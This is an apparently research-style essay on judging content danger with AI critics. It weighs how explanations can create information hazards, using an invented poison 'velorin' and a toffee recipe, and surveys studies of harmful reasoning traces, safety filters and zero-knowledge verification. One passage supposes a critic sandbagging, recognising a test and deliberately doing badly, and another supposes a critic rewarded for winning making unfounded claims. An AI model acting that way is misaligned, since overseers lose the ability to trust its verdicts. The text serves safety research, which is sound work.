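Weak-to-strong training has one clear advantage over debate and prover-verifier games because nobody has to write down why a text is dangerous. The contractor marks each page, and experts mark a sample as a check. No one has to explain to the contractor why step five of the velorin page works, so the training produces no new explanation that could help a poisoner.

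This method makes the student's verdict hard to check. If the student flags the supplier's data sheet, the contractor can't tell whether it did so because the drying time is missing or because the sheet names a solvent. An expert could read the sheet and decide, but a developer who asks the student for its reasons gives up the method's main advantage.

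## When explaining a danger creates one

A developer who asks a model why it flagged a page may get an information hazard in reply. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) limits that term to risks from true information. The velorin page with steps four and seven swapped barely qualifies because its instructions are false, but a correct explanation of the error easily could.

### Hazards of data, ideas and attention

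A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea alone. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out something potent, even if it is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many options and does not know which is best.

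A critic explaining velorin could create any of these. Giving the right drying time for the powder would reveal data. Remarking that damp powder ruins most attempts would reveal an idea, from which a chemist could work out the drying time. The critic could also draw attention to a danger without mentioning any chemistry. Suppose a library describes 200 poisons, of which only 4 could injure many people. A poisoner who picked one at random would have a 2% chance of picking one of the 4, but a critic who named them would raise that to 100%. A judge who calls each recipe harmless because it is already in the library would overlook this, since the library has no such shortlist.

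Bostrom notes that this problem affects defensive work in general, because the better people identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. But he also warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy can convince an enemy that the hidden idea is valuable. In many cases, he thinks the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large. He does not estimate how common or serious the harms are.

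For a single explanation, the formula for danger suggests a measure:

*added uplift = p₂ − p₁*

Here *p₁* is a reader's chance of causing harm with the text alone, as before, and *p₂* is the chance with both the text and the explanation. In the earlier example, the velorin page with swapped steps lowered a poisoner's chance of success from 2.0% to 1.5%. If a debater explains the mistake and the chance rises to 20%, the explanation has added 18.5 percentage points.

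### The argument in five premises

The worry is easier to assess when its premises are separate:

1. A judge without expertise cannot see the danger in a technical text.
2. To convince that judge, a critic has to show a specific route from the text to the harm.
3. The route contains information that the text lacks.
4. That information would help someone who wants to cause harm.
5. Such a person may get to read it.

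If all five are true, a developer who asks a critic to explain dangers will sometimes add to them. The argument is an inference, and no published experiment appears to have tested it as a whole.

### Whether the judge needs a route

Blocking every page that a judge does not understand would remove the need for explanations, but if 37 of every 1,000 technical pages are dangerous, it would block 963 harmless pages to stop 37. It would also let the supplier's data sheet through, because the contractor would think a list of drying times was easy to understand. The argument does have limits, since a critic has nothing to add about texts whose danger anyone can recognise.

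A better objection is that a critic with a good record could give its verdict without reasons. Content filters seem to work well this way. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter filter that outputs only a label. It averaged 77.3 at recognising harmful responses, compared with 76.6 and 77.1 for two versions of a 3-billion-parameter filter that reasons first. However, these benchmarks cover general harms, and a contractor who accepts a verdict on specialist chemistry without reasons is no longer supervising the critic but simply trusting it.

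Asking for reasons only helps if the contractor can test them. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026), a study of filters that explain their verdicts on harmful memes, warns that invented reasons can make a wrong decision look well justified. A critic could just as easily invent a route from a harmless page to a poisoning. The contractor therefore has to insist on claims specific enough to check, which pushes an honest critic towards detailing a real route.

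### What the route adds, and for whom

The critic can avoid adding information by quoting the text when judging short stories, because a layperson who sees the decisive line usually understands it. But the contractor has already read the whole data sheet, so hearing the drying time again would change nothing. The critic has to explain that most attempts at velorin fail because the powder is damp, which isn't on the sheet. The wider the expertise gap, the more information the critic has to add, and training it for legibility would probably make it add even more.

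Ron Fouchier, the virologist whose bird flu paper divided NSABB, made the best case that such additions help nobody. When the board objected to the paper's first version, he replied that the information was useless to small terrorist groups and that larger organisations and rogue states could repeat the work without it, according to the Red Deer Advocate, a Canadian newspaper.

The reply is that some readers fall between these groups. Suppose 1,000 would-be poisoners read a critic's explanation:

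| Readers | Number | Chance of success without it | Chance with it | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 900 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Trained chemists | 50 | 20% | 50% | 15 |
| Velorin experts | 50 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Fouchier's objection holds for 950 of these readers, but the explanation still leads to 15 more poisonings. Whether a real case has such a middle group depends on the subject. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, language models gave beginners no measurable advantage on the main task. This supports Fouchier's view of beginners, but the trial did not test trained scientists.

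NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) offers a way to look for this middle group. One of its four signs that scientists should perhaps restrict a finding is that someone could misuse it with little or no additional information and only readily accessible skills, technology and materials. A page that lacks one vital detail may not meet this criterion by itself, but may meet it when combined with an explanation that supplies the detail.

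### Who might read it

Developers keep logs of explanations, send samples to annotators and reuse the text for training, and any of these copies could leak. An explanation's content would matter much less if it never left a closed system, for example if a developer showed it to one judge and then deleted it.

Some developers also produce explanations of harm on purpose. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter whose developers prompted a model to explain in one to five steps why content was harmful, to create examples of reasoning. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a filter that writes a critique after each verdict to make its decisions more transparent. In neither case did the developers request an explanation of how to cause harm. *AprielGuard*'s developers instructed the model to focus on the content's categories of harm, so leaked explanations might reveal little. Developers of a similar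 system for specialist chemistry would have more reason to request details.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking an explanation, and they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 5% with 10 readers and 39% with 100.

Even then, the explanation may be worth writing. The dull velorin text led to 30 extra successes among 1,000 readers. Suppose a critic's explanation persuades the contractor to block it, which prevents all 30, but has a 39% chance of leaking. If a leak would reach 100 poisoners and raise each one's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is 3.9 successes:

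*0.39 × 100 × 0.10 = 3.9*

The developer is much better off. If the leak reached 1,000 poisoners, the expected harm would be 39 and the developer would do better to let the page through. In this example, the answer depends almost entirely on who else reads the explanation.

### How a defence repairs a recipe

The defender, as well as the critic, can reveal something hazardous, even while arguing that the text is harmless. In an invented example, a café sells "lantern toffee", which its rivals want to copy. Someone posts a six-step recipe online, but two of the steps are in the wrong order, so the toffee never sets. A judge who can't cook has to decide whether the page would let a rival make it.

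The defender correctly answers no, and proves it by saying that the recipe fails because step four is wrong. A rival who reads this knows where to look. Two steps can trade places in 15 ways. If the rival guesses that this is the problem and tries one swap per batch, the average number of batches depends on what the defender reveals:

| What the defender says | Swaps left to try | Average batches until the toffee sets |
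|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15, after a failed batch made as written | 9 |
| The recipe fails | 15 | 8 |
| It fails because step four is wrong | 5 | 3 |
| It fails because steps four and six are swapped | 1 | 1 |

The debate can then supply the rest of the correction. The critic replies that any cook could correct the mistake, and names the other step to prove it. Neither debater meant to publish the recipe, but the page and the transcript together now contain it. If the judge passes the page because it doesn't work as written, that verdict is correct only for the page without the transcript. CourtGuard's questions about missing pieces carry the same risk.

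Arguing that a recipe is harmless can even reveal more than arguing that it is dangerous. A critic who proves that the recipe works mostly adds confidence, since the steps are already on the page. But a defender who proves that it fails usually has to identify the fault, which is what someone trying to use the recipe needs to know.

### Six kinds of explanation

Explanations differ greatly in how much they add. The order below, from least to most for a typical reader, is an inference, not a published scale. The examples use the toffee.

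| Kind | Example | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "A rival could use this page" | The page is worth studying |
| Category | "It gives away a secret of sugar work" | What sort of secret to look for |
| Abstract property | "It removes the main reason that copies fail" | One obstacle matters most, and the page overcomes it |
| Route | "A cook could combine it with the café's list of ingredients" | A plan |
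| Missing piece | "The syrup also has to rest for 40 minutes" | A fact that the page lacks |
| Corrected error | "Steps four and six are in the wrong order" | The fault and its repair |

Even without an explanation, a verdict reveals some information. If 37 of 1,000 pages are dangerous, someone searching without help has to study about 27 pages to find each dangerous one, while someone with a list of verdicts can go straight to the 37. A single verdict reveals little, so most of the hazard comes from collecting them in a list.

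*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between general and specific content. It rates a model's reasoning as safe, "potentially harmful" or harmful. Potentially harmful reasoning contains partial or conceptual information that hints at a harmful method without the details needed to carry it out, while harmful reasoning contains details that someone could act on. An abstract property would usually be potentially harmful. A missing piece or a corrected error would be harmful, and a route could be either, depending on how much detail it gives.

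A corrected error comes last in this order because a reader may not suspect that anything is wrong. A cook who notices that a recipe gives no resting time can experiment with it, but one who trusts a wrong step may blame the sugar, the pan or the weather. The order changes for some readers. A chemist who has already planned a route to velorin learns nothing from hearing it again but may need a missing drying time, while a beginner may gain more from the plan.

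The explanations that reveal least are also the least useful to a judge. If a critic says that a page "removes the main obstacle", the contractor can't test the claim unless someone more knowledgeable can vouch for it. A critic who describes a route at least gives the contractor something to question.

### Harmful content in reasoning traces

Studies of reasoning models offer some indirect evidence about explanations. These models write a *reasoning trace*, text in which they work through a request, before giving a final answer. A trace can go into the practical details of a harmful request even if the final answer is a refusal.

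In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from public collections that include harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards. Two model judges scored every trace and answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on 20 safety principles. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if it scored at least 4 on any principle. The table shows six of the models.

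| Model | Average score, trace | Average score, answer | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 1.047 | 1.019 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.033 | 1.011 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 1.059 | 1.039 | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 1.022 | 1.013 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.091 | 1.086 | 1.57% | 1.69% |
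| Gemini-Flash-3 | 1.021 | 1.019 | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Traces scored worse than answers on average in all 15 models, but the gaps were tiny. The largest, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was 0.028 points. Each figure is an average over 20 principles, so that gap totals just over half a point per prompt.

The more important cases are unsafe traces followed by safe answers, because checking only the answer would miss them. They ranged from 0.02% of outputs for GPT-OSS-20B (about 8 prompts) to 3.05% for DeepMath-Zero-7B (about 1,250). In six of the 15 models, however, unsafe answers after safe traces were more common. The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini-Flash-3, were also among the models tested, which may have affected the scores. On 80 samples, the judges agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

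In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (August 2026) reported much higher rates but a similarly small gap. They collected 5,000 outputs from four small models and rated 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. Two of the models were versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, so the rates are weak evidence about models in ordinary use.

Other work suggests that harmful reasoning traces and harmful answers usually go together. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested models on 1,000 harmful prompts. Most frontier models rarely reasoned in harmful ways, and when models did, their answers tended to be harmful too.

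Some steps in harmful reasoning traces closely resemble hazardous explanations. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by their role in the reasoning. One category covers checking whether harmful instructions are accurate, and another covers finding a way around an obstacle. A critic does much the same when it corrects an error or supplies a missing piece. About 69% of the sentences were in harmful categories, but the dataset includes only traces already rated harmful or partly harmful, so this figure doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

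Filters are also less accurate on traces. Of the 18 that Wu and colleagues tested, 14 did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on traces. The best filter on traces had an F1 score of 84%, compared with 86% on answers. *ReasoningShield* reports far larger drops for older tools. One of them, WildGuard, scored 54% on answers from Claude-Sonnet-3.7 and 21% on the model's traces. A developer who relies on a filter built for answers may therefore miss many hazardous explanations in traces.

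Removing the hazardous sentences automatically would be even harder. When Wu and colleagues asked the filters to quote the evidence for their verdicts on traces, the best filter scored about 15% for overlap with the reference evidence. Some of that shortfall may come from disagreement over how much text to quote.

These models were answering requests, not judging a text or trying to convince anyone that it was dangerous. The figures may understate the problem for critics, because a model that intends to refuse can stop as soon as it recognises what the user wants, whereas a critic wins by showing how the harm would happen. They may also overstate it, because many of the prompts were attempts to provoke harmful output, which a critic reading ordinary chemistry would rarely see. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would measure how much uplift critics' explanations add when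 the procedures are harmless.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have already had to decide how much to reveal about a danger. In autumn 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers, one by Ron Fouchier and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Both described genetic changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets.

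In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). In terms of the toffee table, readers would learn an abstract property but not the route or the missing pieces. But the government could not explain its concern without revealing that the experiments had worked. Bostrom points out that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it, so the public warning was a mild idea hazard.

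Fouchier complained that he had hoped for an explanation of the risks and found none. Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that the secrecy also damaged the board's credibility, because outsiders filled the gap with mistaken assumptions and inaccurate leaks that its members could not correct without breaking confidentiality. A contractor given a verdict without reasons would have even less to go on than the experts who resented one.

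The plan to publish only part of the papers also depended on getting the omitted details to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for dangerous flu strains, and the journals agreed to consider the plan only on that condition. By March 2012, NSABB had learned that the government still had no secure way to share them. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed and no agency was willing to take this on.

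That month the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It heard new evidence about their value for tracking the virus, a clarification from one author about how deadly the altered virus was to ferrets, and a classified briefing from security officials. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. In its statement, NSABB (2012) said that the revised data did not appear to enable immediate misuse and that knowledge of specific mutations might improve surveillance.

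The less restrictive verdict therefore came after more information, some of it given in secret. An explanation can show that a text is safer than it looked, but the five premises treat it only as a way to convince a judge that a text is dangerous. Too much changed between the two meetings to tell which information mattered most, and the lack of a secure way to share the details was also a reason to publish.

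In 2024, another group of scientists published a detailed warning. According to JCVI, a genomics institute, the 38 authors from nine countries argued that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules could pose serious risks to people, animals and plants, and released a 300-page report with their article. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* gives two reasons for going public: well-meaning researchers might otherwise have created the bacteria without knowing the risks, and the technical barriers were so high that the warning gave potential attackers little they could use soon. Neither reason applies to the velorin data sheet, because nobody would make velorin by accident for lack of a public warning, and a trained chemist could use the missing drying time the same afternoon.

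## Judging danger without seeing the full explanation

A developer who wants a critic's help without producing a written guide to making velorin can limit who reads the critic's argument, how much detail it contains, or its subject. Each limit also removes a way of checking whether the critic is right.

### Fewer readers

The simplest restriction is to show the argument only to cleared experts. A cleared chemist could read the critic's whole case about the drying time and look for mistakes, so no detail is lost and the judge is better qualified. But the contractor has to trust the chemist, who could probably have judged the page without a critic. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for studies of uplift, in which government AI safety institutes would keep sensitive study plans in access-controlled repositories and have independent reviewers examine the methods before data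 collection. The same institutes could hold critics' arguments, but reviewing them would still take scarce expert time.

Alternatively, a model could read the argument, give a one-word verdict and keep no transcript. Arms-control researchers have tried something similar with *information barriers*, machines that measure a nuclear warhead but show the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain that both sides have to trust the machine. The warhead's owner must be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it works as designed, even though the owner has probably had the machine in storage. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, say that such machines are open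 to tampering and snooping, and that a trusted version has been difficult to build.

Using a model as the judge creates the same difficulty. The developer must be sure that no copy of the argument survives, and outsiders need assurance that the developer has not tuned the judge to approve its own products. If no transcript is kept, nobody can learn why a verdict was wrong.

A compromise is to encrypt the transcript and split the key among five people, so that opening it requires any three of them. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique, called secret sharing, to protect the key to a list of hazardous DNA. Splitting the transcript's key this way would let investigators examine a disputed verdict, but the hazardous text would still exist.

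### What a bare verdict is worth

If the contractor sees only "dangerous" or "safe", the value of that verdict depends on the critic's error rates and on how common hazards are. Suppose a critic tested on harmless stand-ins catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of safe texts. If *h* is the share of texts that are hazardous, then:

*chance that a flagged text is hazardous = 0.95h ÷ (0.95h + 0.10(1 − h))*

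The table applies this to 100,000 texts.

| | One text in ten is hazardous | One in a thousand is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Safe texts flagged | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged text is hazardous | 51% | 0.9% |
| Chance that a passed text is hazardous | 0.6% | 0.006% |

The critic is equally accurate in both columns, but a flagged text has about an even chance of being dangerous in one and less than a one-in-a-hundred chance in the other. If hazards are as rare as in the latter column, a contractor who blocks every flagged text will block about 105 safe texts for each dangerous one.

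If one text in a thousand is hazardous, a flagged text has a 51% chance of being hazardous only if the critic wrongly flags no more than about one safe text in 1,100. A developer who gets a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict can raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more hazards. Adding critics helps if their mistakes are independent. With three such critics, a text that all three flag has a 46% chance of being hazardous, and requiring all three to agree still catches 86% of hazards. Critics built from similar models probably share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

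A bare verdict is more useful for deciding what an expert should read. Even when hazards are rare, the critic narrows 100,000 texts to 10,085 and misses only five hazards. At ten minutes per text, reading the remaining texts would still take almost 1,700 hours.

### Testing the critic on harmless stand-ins

To estimate the critic's error rates, a developer could have it judge recipes for pottery glazes or lantern toffee, where it can argue in full and experts can check every claim. The developer would then accept the critic's verdicts on velorin without explanations, and so would never have to ask it to write anything hazardous. But the tests provide no direct evidence that the critic judges poisons well.

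Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to choose stand-ins, which they call proxy tasks, for experiments on uplift. Using it to test a critic would be an extension of their framework. They describe each task with 18 numbers, for features such as the chemistry it requires, the tools it needs and whether its effects are reversible. A formula turns the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score, *S*. Researchers would then measure how well results on one task predict results on another, and fit a curve that converts *S* into the chance that a stand-in is valid. In a worked example, a harmless biology task and a hazardous one have an *S* of 0.78:

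*chance of validity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78)) = 0.88*

Vaccaro and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. On the same curve, a stand-in with no similarity to the hazardous task would have a 68% chance of being valid. "Valid" is also a low standard in this example, since it requires only a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks. At that level, uplift on the stand-in accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the hazardous task. The two tasks differ most on the features that concern risk, such as how widely the harm could spread.

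A more basic difficulty is that measuring the correlation requires results from the hazardous task, and the stand-in was supposed to make those results unnecessary. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a stand-in predicts results on similar tasks. If those tasks are all harmless, applying the stand-in to a hazardous task is still an extrapolation.

A critic that judges pottery glazes well could still fail on poisons. It may know less about poisons, or it may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which Vaccaro and colleagues call sandbagging. The writer of a hazardous page may also try to make it look innocent, while potters have no reason to disguise their recipes.

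Simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* show how much a judge's performance can change between two sets of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers and then accepted or rejected them. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without revision. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. A developer who tested Haiku only on the science questions would have badly overestimated how well it could judge answers on the harder exam.

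If the critic caught only 70% of hazards about velorin and wrongly flagged 20% of safe texts, it would miss six times as many hazards. When one text in ten is hazardous, the chance that a flagged text is hazardous would also fall from 51% to 28%. Cleared experts could check for such a decline by running the critic on a small secret set of real hazards and publishing only its score. If it caught 57 out of 60, the developer could be 95% confident that its true detection rate was between 86% and 99%.

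### Arguments without the details

A critic can also give an abstract reason, for example that a page removes the main cause of failed attempts. The contractor can then ask whether such a page would break the company's rules, but still can't test the claim. A critic rewarded for winning could also make the same claim about every page.

Random audits would discourage this. The critic would seal its full written argument and give the contractor only the abstract version. A cleared expert would then open a random sample of the sealed arguments. The seal could be a *cryptographic commitment*, a digital sealed envelope whose contents the writer cannot change later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses commitments in a prototype for tracking warheads. If 10% of the critic's abstract claims had no good argument behind them, an expert who opened 20 sealed arguments would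 have an 88% chance of finding at least one such claim. The audit shows how far to trust the critic in general, but gives the contractor no new way to check the velorin page.

### Proofs that reveal only that a claim is true

Cryptographers have a stronger tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. An ordinary proof usually also reveals why the claim is true. For example, the natural way to prove that a number is not prime is to write down its factors. Glaser and colleagues explain zero-knowledge proofs with a game of marbles.

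Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both buckets. If each bag held 37 marbles and each bucket 5,812, he finds 5,849 in both. He knows that the bags match, but he can't work out the 37 because he never saw the 5,812. If Alice had rigged one pair, there was only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave it for last, and they can repeat the game to make cheating harder.

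The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. An inspector wants to know whether a warhead matches a reference warhead, but an image of either would reveal its design. In the procedure Philippe and colleagues describe, the owner secretly preloads a set of detectors with the "negative" of the reference image. A neutron beam then passes through the warhead and adds that warhead's image. If the two warheads match, each detector ends up with the count it would have had with nothing in the beam, so the picture shows only random noise.

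The inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors to use on which warhead, so if the owner prepares a special negative for a fake, the inspector may use it on the genuine one. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, indicated that the method could detect the removal of material while revealing nothing about the design. Philippe and colleagues later tested the idea with metal cubes in place of a warhead. They could confirm that an arrangement matched without learning what it was, and identify arrangements that differed significantly.

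This works only if the inspector already has a reference warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. The secrets also stay hidden only if the owner is honest, because a fake leaves a visible pattern on the detectors. Above all, the method proves only that two objects are the same. A similar proof about text could show that a page matches one that experts have already judged dangerous, but it could not show whether a new page is dangerous.

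### Proving that software has a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software faces much the same choice as a critic. Publishing the details could help attackers, but the software's maker may ignore a private warning. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets the finder prove that a flaw exists without revealing the input that triggers it.

The tool turns a claim of the form "I know an input that makes this program break this rule" into a very large calculation. The rule might be that a program must not use memory outside the area set aside for it. The program and the rule are public, and the input is private. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the calculation came out as claimed. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that proof systems require the statement to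 be written as a fixed network of additions and multiplications.

Cuéllar and colleagues tried the method on three flaws that developers had already fixed. The proof took less than four minutes for a small image converter and about 37 hours for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The proof still revealed a little, including the kind of flaw and an upper limit on how many steps the program needed to reach it.

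The OpenSSL flaw leaked users' private data, and defining such a leak precisely took extra work. The researchers had to mark in the program which data were private and where data left the system, without giving away the flaw. They deliberately defined a leak narrowly, so that a proof would show that data had leaked and not just that they might have. This means the tool cannot prove some real leaks. If defining a leak in a program is this difficult, defining danger in a page of chemistry will be much harder.

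In March 2026, Google announced that future quantum computers could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than people had thought (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). It published the resource estimates and a zero-knowledge proof but kept the designs secret.

Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that mistakes in Google's checking program allowed a valid-looking proof of a false claim. Google fixed the program, and the company's scientific claims stood. But anyone relying on such a proof has to trust the code that states the claim as well as the mathematics.

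*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an outside researcher matched the hidden designs in about two months. Craig Gidney, who created them at Google, acknowledged that just knowing a solution existed was useful, and concluded, "We should just publish openly." A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a claim but still reveals that the claim is true. If a critic proved that the velorin page works, a poisoner whose first batch failed would know that it was worth trying again.

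### Screening DNA orders in private

Companies that make DNA to order want to know whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. But the customer's order may be a trade secret, and a public list of hazards could guide an attacker. SecureDNA, a system that Baum and colleagues built, keeps both the order and the list private.

The system cuts each order into short overlapping pieces, scrambles them with a one-way code, and looks for exact matches in a list of hazards scrambled in the same way. Several servers each hold part of the key, so neither the DNA company nor the database can unscramble the other's data. The company receives a verdict of accepted, alert or denied. If the matched hazard is already public, the company can also see which pieces matched.

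In a test on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, SecureDNA would have denied about 0.4% of the genes. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so none was a random false alarm. Some customers may still have had good reasons for ordering these genes, and authorised laboratories can apply for exemptions.

SecureDNA also limits how fast anyone can submit queries, because enough yes-or-no answers would reveal the list. A critic that gives only verdicts on recipes would need a similar limit, since verdicts on many versions of one recipe could show which version works. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) warns that if the encryption of SecureDNA's connections failed, the system would protect only the secrecy of orders.

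The screening is so precise because experts decided in advance which sequences were hazardous, and the system only has to find matches. A developer could screen text the same way, against a hidden list of known hazardous pages. That would catch a copied velorin recipe but miss a new one, and it would miss the supplier's data sheet unless an expert had already listed it.

### Checks that a person can carry out

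A person can sometimes rely on a model's claim without seeing inside the model. Besides a claim with a definite answer and checks with a known chance of exposing a false one, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires the person to carry out each check correctly with at least a known probability, whatever the model says. If *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly, the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

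*1 − c(1 − q)*

In one example, a person checks a conference timetable for clashes by testing one of 100 requirements at random. A timetable with a single clash would pass 99% of correct checks. If the person does 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad timetable below 5%. A good timetable would almost never pass that many, because the person would fail it by mistake first. In another example, each check of a matrix multiplication has at least a 50% chance of exposing an error, so five checks are enough if the person rarely makes mistakes.

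The contractor can't check step five of the velorin page at all, so *c* is 0 and the formula gives 1. Passed checks therefore add no evidence for that step, however many there are.

The method also doesn't keep the argument secret, because the model still has to supply any details the person asks about. A contractor who questioned step five would receive the explanation the developer wanted to withhold. Under the privacy condition in the paper's appendix, a program without the model's private knowledge must be able to produce a convincing imitation of the whole conversation. The paper does not show how to meet this condition for conversations with language models. Its two examples meet it only because the model tells the person nothing the person couldn't have calculated. The contractor, however, needs a critic because they can't work out the chemistry themselves.

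### Which parts of danger have a precise test

All these methods need an exact statement to check. The table applies that requirement to the five parts of a verdict on danger. Applying it this way is an inference, since none of these works tried to prove that a text is dangerous.

| Part of the verdict | What a proof could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the procedure works | A given simulation predicts success | Whether the simulation matches a real flask |
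| What the text adds | The text matches an entry in a fixed list of public documents | Whether a source outside the list contains it |
| Who could use it | Success rates in a set of trial records differ by a stated amount | Whether the records are honest and the participants resemble poisoners |
| How severe the harm would be | An estimate follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are right |
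| How much added harm is too much | A number is above a written limit | What the limit should be |

Software is the most promising case. The computer that runs a harmful program can also test it, so proving that the program works requires no separate simulation. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs that a secret series of transactions would exploit a flaw in a blockchain. The proof reveals the state of the accounts before and after the transactions but hides the steps in between, so a reader can see that money would disappear without learning the method. Someone would still have to judge how many systems had the flaw and whether attackers already knew about it.

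For velorin, the most practical proof would show that a page's content is already publicly available. A developer could prove that the page matches a document in a sealed collection of library books without telling the contractor which one, so that the proof doesn't direct anyone to it. This would help clear pages that look alarming but only repeat public information.
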